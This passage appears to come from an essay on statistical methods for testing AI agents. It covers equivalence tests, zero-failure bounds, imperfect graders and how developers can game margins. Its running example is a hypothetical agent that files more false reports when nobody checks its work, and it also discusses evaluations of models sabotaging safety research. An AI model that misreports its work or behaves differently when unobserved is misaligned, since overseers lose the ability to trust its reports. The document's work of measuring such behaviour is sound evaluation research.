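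The chance of catching a false report is the easiest of these numbers to get wrong. The margin is for jobs that nobody reviews, where the agent is most likely to misreport and people may discover a false report only when something breaks. A developer could overestimate the chance by basing it on ordinary use, where reviewers read much of the agent's work and catch most of its mistakes.

The number of jobs doesn't appear in the formula because the company's savings and losses both grow in proportion to it. A company with ten times as many jobs can therefore tolerate ten times as many false reports. This stops being true when the harm falls on people who get none of the savings, or when it is so bad that the total number of failures is what matters.

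### Why one margin cannot serve for everything

Suppose the behavior is sabotage of software that hospitals depend on. Safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts, and the public will accept no more than one successful attempt per century. With a million jobs a day, there are 365 million a year. The limit is then

0.01 successes per year / (365 million jobs × 0.01) = 1 attempt in 365 million jobs

The margin of 5 per 1,000 would allow about 50 successful sabotage attempts a day. Applying the stricter limit of 1 in 365 million to everything would be just as unwise. The agent's 8 extra false reports per 1,000 would be almost three million times that limit, even if each one took ten minutes of a customer's time. Ordinary testing also couldn't measure a rate anywhere near that low. For sabotage, the limit should apply to the rate itself rather than to a difference.

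A developer therefore needs to sort failures by severity and set a separate limit for each class. The agent's 12 unchecked false reports might consist of 11 about the color of a button and 1 about a backup that doesn't exist. All 12 would count equally in a single total, and a margin based on their average severity would be far too strict for the button reports and far too lenient for the backup report. The plan written before the first run should include this sorting, along with the choice of comparison and statistical test.

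Kayatta's objection still has some force. No statistic shows how much loss a company should tolerate or how many disasters a century are acceptable, and the developer shouldn't decide this alone when other people bear the harm. But a judge has to assess a gap that both sides have already seen, while a developer can publish the costs, the chance of correction and the resulting margin before the first run. A critic who expects people to catch half of the false reports rather than 90 percent can then calculate that the margin should be 1.7 per 1,000 rather than 5.

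Even with an agreed margin, the agent's 2,000 runs are not enough. They are consistent with a true difference as large as 17 per 1,000, so with a margin of 5 per 1,000, the agent could be well within the limit or have a difference more than three times the limit.

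## Making the developer prove absence with equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference. This makes it too easy for a developer to claim that the agent behaves the same with and without a check, because a test with too little data to detect a difference will not reject that assumption. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the developer has to collect enough data to reject it.

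### Who gains from a weak test

Under Title VII the plaintiff has to prove the disparity, as HR-Guide's *EEO* notes, so the low power that Collins and Morris found in small samples usually helps the employer. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) gives an example in which a policy harms 60 percent of a protected group and 48 percent of everyone else, in samples of 200 and 257. If the true ratio of the two rates is 1.25, a test of whether it exceeds 1.2 will detect this only about 12 percent of the time. The article adds that a false alarm harms the defendant, while a missed effect leaves the protected group subject to the policy.

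A court may favor the defendant when the figures are unclear, to avoid punishing bad luck. But a developer who publishes a claim of absence is asking other people to rely on the model, and they may be harmed if the claim is wrong. The developer also chooses the number of runs, and an ordinary test with fewer runs is more likely to miss a difference, which works in the developer's favor. For example, cutting the agent's test from 1,000 runs per condition to 200 raises the z-test's chance of missing a difference between rates of 4 and 12 per 1,000 from about 50 percent to about 90 percent.

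Requiring high power helps, but it isn't enough. Suppose the developer makes the 1,950 runs per condition needed for 80 percent power to detect that difference of 8 per 1,000, and the agent makes 8 false reports in checked runs and 17 in unchecked ones. The p-value is 0.07, so the developer can report that a well-powered test found no significant difference. Yet the data are compatible with up to about 9 extra false reports per 1,000, so they don't rule out the difference the developer designed the test to detect.

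### Two one-sided tests

Let *d* be the true rate of false reports in unchecked runs minus the true rate in checked runs, and let Δ be the margin. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that *d* is at least Δ or at most −Δ. The standard procedure splits this into two tests, using the observed difference *D* and its standard error *SE*, which is the standard deviation that *D* would have over many repetitions of the experiment:

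(*D* + Δ) / *SE* > 1.645 rules out a difference of −Δ or lower

(Δ − *D*) / *SE* > 1.645 rules out a difference of Δ or higher

Each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing when the true difference is exactly at that test's limit. The developer can declare equivalence only if both tests pass. Since the true difference can't be too high and too low at once, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5 percent.

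A confidence interval gives the same result. As *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) explains, both tests succeed exactly when the 90 percent interval for the difference lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because it leaves out 5 percent at each end, one end for each test.

The developer needs only the upper limit, because it claims only that false reports are more common without a check by at most a stated amount, Δ. An agent that was more honest when nobody checked would not contradict that claim. This one-sided version is a non-inferiority test, and the agent passes if *D* + 1.645 × *SE* is below Δ.

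Equivalence testing comes from statistics and drug trials, where a company may need to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, or that a copy of a drug is absorbed like the original. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) traces a test with a fixed margin to a 1959 textbook by Erich Lehmann. Other statisticians brought the method into medicine in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Donald Schuirmann introduced the two one-sided tests in 1981. International guidelines for clinical trials later called for a margin set in advance, based on "both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement". European draft rules from 2025 keep this approach.

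### Four possible results

An ordinary test and an equivalence test start from different assumptions, so a developer can run both on the same data. Here are four invented results for the agent, with a margin of 5 per 1,000.

| False reports, checked and unchecked | Runs in each condition | Difference per 1,000, with 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 120 | 10,000 | 8.0 (5.9 to 10.1) | Different |
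| 40 and 45 | 10,000 | 0.5 (−1.0 to 2.0) | Negligible |
| 40 and 65 | 10,000 | 2.5 (0.8 to 4.2) | Both |
| 4 and 6 | 1,000 | 2.0 (−3.2 to 7.2) | Undecided |

"Both" means that the difference is probably real but smaller than the margin, which is common with large samples. A small sample usually leaves the question undecided, and an ordinary test would then show no significant difference, just as it would for the negligible result.

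A comparison of two audio models comes close to showing both that they differ and that they are equivalent within the chosen margin. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), the 90 percent interval for the difference in ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229 on a five-point scale, entirely above zero but inside the margin of 0.25. Both findings are borderline, since a 95 percent interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.25.

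### Showing that a hiring ratio is above 0.8

Employers could also carry the burden of proof, with the four-fifths rule as the margin. A regulator would check whether the data rule out a true impact ratio of 0.8 or less, rather than whether the observed ratio is above 0.8. This requires a confidence interval for the ratio. According to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*, Morris and Lobsenz proposed reporting such an interval in 2000, after finding that significance tests at the 5 percent level had low power.

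They worked with the logarithm of the ratio, which varies more symmetrically than the ratio itself. If the groups have selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the standard error of the logarithm is approximately

*SE* = √[(1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂*p*₂)]

Multiplying the observed ratio by *e* to the power of −1.645 × *SE* gives the lower end of the 90 percent interval, and changing the minus sign to a plus gives the upper end. In the exam with 40 applicants, the ratio is 0.6 and the standard error is 0.41, so the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.17. With ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.74, which is entirely below 0.8.

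Who bears the burden of proof matters a lot in small samples. In the earlier example, 50 applicants from each group take an exam, and the true pass rates are 50 and 35 percent. An ordinary z-test would find no significant difference about two times in three, but an employer who had to show that the ratio of pass rates was above 0.8 would succeed less than 2 percent of the time. The stricter test would also fail most innocent employers in samples this small. If both groups' true pass rate were 50 percent, the employer would succeed only about 30 percent of the time.

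The number of applicants needed from each group for an 80 percent chance of success, when the groups truly have the same selection rate *p*, is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − *p*) / [*p*(ln 0.8)²]

| True selection rate in both groups | Applicants needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 250 |
| 10% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 4,700 |

These figures are for the one-sided test. To show that neither group is at a disadvantage, an employer would also have to rule out a ratio of 1.25 or more, which raises the first figure to about 340. Few employers that hire one applicant in twenty will ever have 4,700 applicants from each group, so most of them would fail a legal requirement to provide this proof, however they hired.

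*Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) offers an alternative for small samples. It combines the hiring data with a starting assumption about the ratio, and repeats the calculation with assumptions that favor the plaintiff, the defendant or neither. This gives a probability for each possible ratio, which a court can compare with the civil standard of "more likely than not".

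If a court starts with no preference for any ratio, the data from the 40 applicants give a probability of about 76 percent that the true ratio is below 0.8. That probability drops to about 24 percent if the court starts out 95 percent sure that the ratio is between about 0.68 and 1.48, with 1 in the middle. Such a wide gap suggests that the court is relying more on its assumptions than on the data from the 40 applicants.

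### The agent fails

In the false-report test, the agent made 8 more false reports per 1,000 runs without a check than with one, with a standard error of 3.98. The upper bound on the true difference is therefore 8 + 1.645 × 3.98, or about 14.5 per 1,000. (The interval given earlier reached 17 because it left 2.5 percent above its upper end instead of 5 percent, and used a more cautious formula.) The data exclude a larger difference, but the agent still fails with a margin of 10 per 1,000 (1 percentage point), and fails by more with the margin of 5 per 1,000 derived from the cost of uncaught errors.

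The failure means the developer hasn't shown that the difference is negligible, though the true difference may still be within the margin. More runs could settle the question, but the number needed depends heavily on the margin. This table assumes that the agent makes 8 false reports per 1,000 runs with or without checking.

| Margin per 1,000 runs | Runs needed in each condition for 80% power |
|---|---|
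| 10 | 980 |
| 5 | 3,900 |
| 1.7 | 34,000 |
| 0.9 | 121,000 |

An agent with a small real difference needs more runs. If the true rates were 4 and 6 per 1,000, showing that the difference is below 5 per 1,000 would take about 6,800 runs in each condition. If they were 4 and 12, more runs would not help, because they would only make it clearer that the difference exceeds the margin. The developer therefore has no reason to run a small test, and it has a reason to run a large one if it believes the agent is honest.

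The 5 percent level now limits how often the developer wrongly declares there is no problem, rather than how often it wrongly finds one. For a serious failure, 5 percent may be too high. At 1 percent, the upper bound on the agent's difference rises from 14.5 to about 17 per 1,000.

These formulas don't work when the agent makes no false reports. The calculated standard error is then zero, so the agent would pass after a single pair of runs, however small the margin. This case needs a bound for a single rate instead.

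### Equivalence tests on language models

Researchers have used these tests on language models, with margins from several sources. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) compared DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, with a set of baseline models on 100 sensitive questions about China and 100 about the United States. Other models scored the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The margin was 2.81 standard deviations of the baseline models' average scores, which was intended to cover 99.5 percent of the ordinary variation among models.

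With GPT-4o as the grader, R1 scored 4.86 points above the baseline average on China, far outside the margin of 0.37, so it failed the equivalence test. On American topics it scored 0.21 points above the average, within the margin of 0.42, and passed with a p-value of 0.037. The margin was larger on American topics only because the baseline models differed more from one another. With the margin from the China questions, the p-value would have been about 0.09, and R1 would have failed.

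The spread among models is a poor basis for a safety margin. The more the baseline models vary, the more bias the test allows. On questions about the company Meta, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the grader, the margin was almost a full point. And if every baseline model shared a bias, a new model with the same bias would pass. Arbabi and Kerschbaum accept that their method measures only relative bias. They also label any model that fails "potentially relatively biased". That label is too strong in general, because a model can fail when there are too few questions.

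Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, avoided choosing a margin. He altered the internal computations of language models as they ran, then asked them whether anything had changed. In comparison runs, he asked the same question without altering anything. He measured how often a model's answers correctly ranked an altered run above an unaltered one, counting ties as half. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the figure was about 50.07 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

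With so many pairs, even this tiny advantage was statistically significant. Ferrara therefore calculated the smallest margin at which an equivalence test would succeed, and found that the advantage was below 0.11 percentage points at the 5 percent level. The advantage was thus both significantly different from zero and equivalent to zero within that margin. He argues that no monitoring system could use so weak a signal.

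However, the bound accounts only for chance. Ferrara left out pairs with answers that couldn't be parsed. When he instead counted an unreadable answer as no sign of detection, his main measure of discrimination changed sign and became about 31 times as large, far outside the bound. He takes this as a reason not to treat the small positive result as detection, which seems right. It also means that 0.11 points greatly overstates the precision of the result. A developer who drops unreadable logs from the agent's test could overstate precision in the same way, so the bound should be calculated with those logs counted each way.

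### Bad measurement makes the test easier to pass

Reversing the burden of proof stops a developer from benefiting from a small sample, but not from a poor grader. Suppose an agent's true rates in the two conditions are 4 and 12 false reports per 1,000 runs, and the grader catches only half of them. The measured rates will be about 2 and 6. With 100,000 runs in each condition, the upper bound on the measured difference is about 4.5 per 1,000. If the equivalence margin is 5 per 1,000, the agent will pass, although the true difference is 8.

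Ferrara dealt with this problem by training a version of one model to report the alterations. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so the method could detect the ability when a model had it. He also trained a simple program to detect the alterations from the models' internal activity. It was 75 percent accurate for one model and 96 percent for another, so the internal activity contained information about the alterations that was missing from the models' answers.

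The agent's developer could do the same. It could train a copy of the agent to misreport more often when nobody will check, then confirm that the copy fails the full test. It could also mix known false reports into those the grader reviews, and divide the measured difference by the share the grader catches. A copy trained to lie crudely may be easier to catch than an agent that developed the tendency by itself, so catching the copy is only a minimum requirement.

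### Choosing a margin in order to pass

The most common objection to equivalence tests is that anybody can pass by choosing a wide enough margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the margin. It compared ten pairs of language models that differed in how they routed text through their internal components. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on its measure of prediction error, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

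A margin can also be too wide for the conclusion that depends on it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to argue that a change meant to affect models' preferences made no difference to their accuracy. But its threshold for a preference effect was the same 5 points, so, as the paper acknowledges, the result is compatible with an effect of that size. The comparison also used only three average scores per condition.

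Fixing the margin before the test prevents a developer from adjusting it to the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixed a margin of 5 percentage points before comparing eight high-scoring models. It justified the margin on the grounds that these models were 30 to 48 points away from another group, so 5 points would hardly matter to someone choosing a model. That is reasonable for choosing a model, but a difference can do a lot of harm even if it is small compared with another difference.

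Writing the margin down early doesn't justify it either. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of 10 percentage points on 40 tasks and recorded it in an internal protocol, but gave no outside reason for it. The observed differences were −10.0 and −9.6 points, close to the limit, so the p-values were 0.50 and 0.47 and the test failed. It might well have passed with a margin of 20 points, and the protocol doesn't explain why 10 was the better choice. Deriving the margin from published costs would provide that explanation.

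Publishing results for several margins also helps, because a reader who rejects the main margin can use another. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set its margin at 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagreed by more than that, and also gave results for 5 and 7 points.

Koobs and Koning go further and would drop the fixed margin. They propose reporting the upper bound itself, as Ferrara did. For the agent, this means publishing "at most 14.5 extra false reports per 1,000, with 95 percent confidence" rather than "failed". Companies can then apply their own costs, which they couldn't do with a pass or fail at somebody else's margin. A company that loses $200 on an average false report can work out that skipping the check will cost it at most about $2.90 per job in extra false reports. If it saves $5 per job in reviewers'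 time, it may decide to skip the check, but a company with the same savings that loses $1,100 per false report should not.

Critics reply that a test is guaranteed to pass when its margin is taken from its own data, so passing proves nothing. One of them, Ng, calculated in 2003 that an identical second experiment would pass with the first experiment's margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that the bound should be judged by how useful it is to someone making a decision, and that its guarantee is as formal as a test's. They are right about the bound, but it doesn't justify calling a result "equivalent", as the critics point out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reflects both points by calling its after-the-fact margins "exclusion bounds" rather than findings of equivalence, and by treating one result with a very wide bound as inconclusive.

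A developer can still manipulate a published bound by choosing the confidence level after the test. The agent's bound is 14.5 per 1,000 at 95 percent confidence but just under 10 at 69 percent, so a developer who wanted a bound below 10 could get one by lowering the confidence level. Koobs and Koning show that choosing the level afterwards breaks the guarantee, and they construct a set of bounds that allows for such a choice. Most developers will find it simpler to fix the level at 95 percent in the plan.

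It is harder to stop a developer from adjusting a model until it passes, which Raghavan and Kim feared would happen with the four-fifths rule. Suppose a developer makes 20 small changes to an agent, with no real effect, and runs a new test after each one. If the true difference is exactly at the margin, each test has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. The developer should finalize the agent before testing it once on jobs not used in its development, and publish any earlier failures with the result.

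## What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the developer retrains the agent, and the new version makes no false reports in 1,000 unchecked runs. The equivalence formulas don't work when there are no failures, but a short calculation still gives an upper bound on the true failure rate.

If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

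*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model shows no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.299 percent. For any large number of runs *n*, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The usual reference for the rule of three is a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, repeat its example of a dye that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule puts an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8 percent, on the new dye's risk, which is twelve times the old risk. If the new dye were as risky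 as the old one, 167 patients would still have no reactions about 78 percent of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read about a complication rate of zero, and say it is valid for more than 30 patients.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million runs a day |
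|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The last column shows how many false reports a day each test is compatible with, not how many to expect. An agent with 1,000 clean runs may never make a false report, but its test is also compatible with 3,000 a day. A million runs a day is not extreme, since people query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

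A test with no failures can also show that the checked and unchecked failure rates are equivalent within a set margin. The unchecked rate can't exceed the checked rate by more than the unchecked rate itself, so 1,000 unchecked runs without a failure rule out an excess above 3 per 1,000. That is within the margin of 5 per 1,000 derived earlier from the consequences of errors. Meeting the strictest margin in that calculation, 0.9 per 1,000, would take about 3,300 runs without a failure.

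### One or two failures

A single false report doesn't make the test worthless. The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. For *k* failures, it is the rate at which a test would produce *k* or fewer only 5 percent of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, adding up the terms from *i* = 0 to *k*

The solution is about 4.7/*n* for one failure and 6.3/*n* for two. For the original agent, which made 12 false reports in 1,000 unchecked runs, it is about 19 per 1,000.

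A developer can use this to plan a test that a good agent will probably pass. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the developer wants to show that it is below 1 in 1,000.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The developer has to choose a row before starting. Bounding one rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 prompts with no failures are enough to bound a harm rate at 1 percent, but detecting that a new model has halved a 1 percent rate takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

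Some researchers use a two-sided version of the bound, which leaves only 2.5 percent above the upper end and gives 3.7/*n* for a clean test. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied the two-sided version, at 99 percent confidence, to many answers from one model to one prompt. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a bound measured at one temperature shouldn't be quoted for another.

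### Runs that resemble one another

Repeated answers to one prompt, each started fresh, are independent draws, so the bound is exact for that prompt. But the developer wants a bound for programming jobs in general, and repeated runs of one job provide less evidence for that than the same number of runs on different jobs.

Suppose the 1,000 clean runs came from 100 jobs, each run ten times. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike runs of the same job are than runs of different jobs, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for perfect agreement. The standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per job. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits this formula to Kish in 1965. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs provide about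 as much information as 180 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.3 to 1.6 percent.

Losses this large occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.26 between answers to the same prompt on its main outcome, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

Kaur warns that the design effect is only an approximation when used this way, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each job its own failure rate. For the 100 jobs, with the same correlation of 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 1.0 percent, compared with 1.6 percent using the design effect. Both are several times the 0.3 percent the developer would get by ignoring the correlation.

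The bigger difficulty is that a clean test gives no information about the correlation, because every run has the same result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for related questions, but these are also zero when there are no failures. The developer has to use the correlation from a similar behavior that did occur, or assume the worst, that each job either always produces a false report or never does. In that worst case, the 1,000 runs count as only 100, and the bound is 3 percent. Running 1,000 different jobs once each avoids the problem and costs about the same, if the developer can find that many.

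Testers also have to make clear what counts as one run. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 test prompts and sampled five answers to each. On four prompts, at least one answer was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.3 and 3.1 percent, but the share of harmful answers is unknown because the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers out of 1,640. Similarly, a tester who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has carried out one run rather than a hundred.

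Different jobs can also be related because they share a condition. If the agent misreports only when a server is overloaded, and the test server never is, all 1,000 jobs will pass. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied doubts about whether tests are independent, using the system that shuts down a nuclear plant in an emergency. They concluded that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to get through a long test without failing.

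### Missed failures

The bound so far assumes that the grader catches every false report. If it catches only a share *s* of them, a clean test bounds the rate of *caught* false reports at 3/*n* and the true rate at 3/(*sn*). With a grader that catches 80 percent, the bound rises by a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.37 percent.

The grader's accuracy is uncertain too. If the developer tests it on 50 known false reports and it catches 40, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 68 percent, which would put the bound at 0.44 percent. Asking the same grader again doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth fewer than two independent ratings.

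Some graders catch far fewer than 80 percent of failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader, used on commercial transaction agents, that caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a grader is uninformative about the true rate. That is too pessimistic if the catch rate is known for the failures in question. With a catch rate of 20 percent, 1,000 runs without a flag still give a bound of 1.5 percent, and 5,000 give the original 0.3 percent. But if nobody has measured the catch rate, the developer can't calculate a bound.

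### False alarms

Suppose a model makes a false report in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and the grader catches 80 percent of false reports but also flags 1 percent of clean runs. In 100,000 runs, the model will make about 10 false reports. The grader will flag about 8 of them, along with about 1,000 clean runs.

The standard correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator of 1978, as set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). With *f* as the share of clean runs that the grader wrongly flags,

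true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This works well for common behaviors. For rare ones, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the error depends mostly on *f* divided by the true rate. If the developer believes *f* is 1.0 percent and it is actually 1.1 percent, the formula will give about 14 false reports per 10,000 runs instead of 1. Measuring *f* precisely enough to prevent this would take around a million runs known to be clean. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate both *s* and *f* from examples labeled by people, but few developers will label a million runs.

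Having people review only the flagged runs takes much less work. Here they would read about 1,000 of the 100,000 runs and, if they judged correctly, find the 8 real false reports. The developer could then calculate the Clopper-Pearson bound from those 8 and divide it by the grader's catch rate.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. A model grader flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed a subset of the flagged runs and judged every run in that subset a false alarm, mainly because the models had given reasonable justifications for choices that weren't ideal. The UK AI Security Institute relied on this review when it reported no confirmed sabotage.

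If people review a random 20 of 50 flagged runs and find only false alarms, the other 30 could still plausibly include as many as five real failures. Souly and colleagues also found it hard to tune their grader without confirmed cases of sabotage. Reviewing flagged runs can't reveal failures the grader missed, and checking a few unflagged runs adds little. If people read 300 of them and find no failures, up to 1 percent of unflagged runs could still be failures, or about 1,000 in a test of 100,000. Planting known failures, as suggested earlier for equivalence tests, is a better way to measure what share of failures the grader catches.

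It is also possible to be too quick to dismiss a flag as false, and a high estimate of the false alarm rate makes this more likely, even though using one seems cautious. Winkler and his colleagues became interested in this problem when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The chance that she had it was about 2 percent using the rule of three's upper bound on the false alarm rate, and about 5 percent using their best estimate of that rate.

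### Twenty behaviors at once

Developers usually test for many behaviors. Suppose 20 of them each have a true rate of 1 in 1,000, and the developer runs a separate test of 3,000 runs for each. The chance that at least one test will show no failures is about 64 percent, the same as when a developer tests 20 versions of one agent. The developer could then publish a bound for that behavior that looks sound but resulted from luck.

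The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the 20 tests, which leaves 0.25 percent for each. The natural logarithm of 0.0025 is about −6, so the bound for a test with no failures becomes 6/*n*, and the developer needs twice as many runs as for a single behavior. With 100 behaviors, the developer would need about two and a half times as many.

The developer can skip this correction if it makes a claim only when all 20 tests are clean. That claim is wrong only if at least one behavior has a rate above the limit, and such a behavior has at most a 5 percent chance of passing its own test. The correction matters when the developer reports each behavior separately, as most developers do.

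### Stopping at a good moment

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and the developer recalculates the bound after every run and stops as soon as it falls below that figure. The developer would stop after 3,000 runs with no failures, 4,740 with one, 6,300 with two or 7,750 with three. The chance of stopping at one of these points is about 11 percent rather than 5, and it keeps growing if the developer continues testing. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to hold at every stopping point, solves this problem, but its intervals are wider.

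Checking the results more often can give an agent extra chances to pass, but not if passing requires no failures from the first run onward. An agent with no failures after 5,000 runs also had none after 3,000, so the later check can't pass an agent that had already failed the earlier one.

Starting over after a failure weakens the evidence from a later test with no failures, as retesting an adjusted agent does, because each new test is another chance to pass by luck. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, about one in 20 batches of 3,000 runs will have no failures.

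After fixing the cause of a failure, the developer can start a new count, or keep the failure and the earlier successes in the old count and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the old count is more conservative. If the agent fails on run 100, for example, the developer would need 4,640 more clean runs instead of 3,000. With the Clopper-Pearson bound, a new count requires more runs if the failure comes after about run 1,740, so a cautious developer would use the larger requirement. For a language model, a fix usually means more training, which can change its behavior on other jobs.

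### How much the starting assumption matters

Calculating the probability that the true rate is below 0.3 percent requires a prior, a starting belief about the rate, which Bayes' rule updates with the data. The rule of three doesn't use a prior, so it doesn't give this probability. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the 95 percent bound after *n* clean runs is about 3/(*n* + 1), practically the same as the rule of three gives.

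But the uniform prior is only one of several that statisticians use to represent ignorance. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives a bound of about 1.9/*n*. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors of the same type can make the bound arbitrarily close to zero. All of these priors would give nearly the same answer if the test had hundreds of failures, but no choice of prior is neutral when it has none.

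Winkler and colleagues therefore want analysts to use prior knowledge. For the new dye, they suggest a prior that averages 0.15 percent, the old dye's risk, and gives a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 0.75 percent. With that prior, the upper bound after 167 patients without a reaction is 0.11 percent, compared with 1.8 percent under the rule of three.

Their example also shows how a fitted curve can mislead. The average risk falls sevenfold, from 0.15 to 0.022 percent, on data that the old dye would have produced 78 percent of the time. The drop is that large because of the particular curve they fitted to those two figures. The curve gives better than even odds, before anyone tried the dye, that the risk was below 1 in 500 million, which few radiologists would accept if asked directly.

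Kaur avoids a full prior by comparing two specific rates. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used test set. This result favors a harm rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by about 14 to 1, but it favors 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur also argues that when harm is common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but it is easy to miss that a single failure can also favor the lower rate. At a rate of 1 percent, 520 prompts would produce about five harmful answers, so seeing just one favors 0.5 percent over 1 percent by about 7 to 1.

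Psychologists have proposed Bayesian methods for adverse impact too. Courey and Oswald (2022), in *Communicating Adverse Impact Analyses Clearly*, point out that a nonsignificant result on an ordinary test means only that the test failed to find a disparity, while a Bayesian analysis can directly support the claim that there is none. They also expected readers to find the Bayesian version clearer. In their experiment, people read short descriptions of a company's hiring statistics in one form or the other. The form mostly made no difference, but readers found the ordinary version easier to interpret when the statistics showed no adverse impact, which is the case where a developer would want to use the Bayesian version.

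Changing the prior made a large difference in the exam with 40 applicants. A test with no failures is at least as sensitive to the prior, so a developer who reports a Bayesian figure should show it for several priors, next to the number of runs and the ordinary bound.

### Very low rates and cheap runs

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when software began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for ten billion hours before failing, so testers would wait more than a million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see one failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

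Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a period without failures gives only even odds that the next period of equal length will also be failure-free. By the same formula, after 1,000 clean runs there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent's next million runs will all be clean. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers who need a typical time to failure of a million hours but test for only a thousand must draw nearly all of their confidence from what they believed beforehand.

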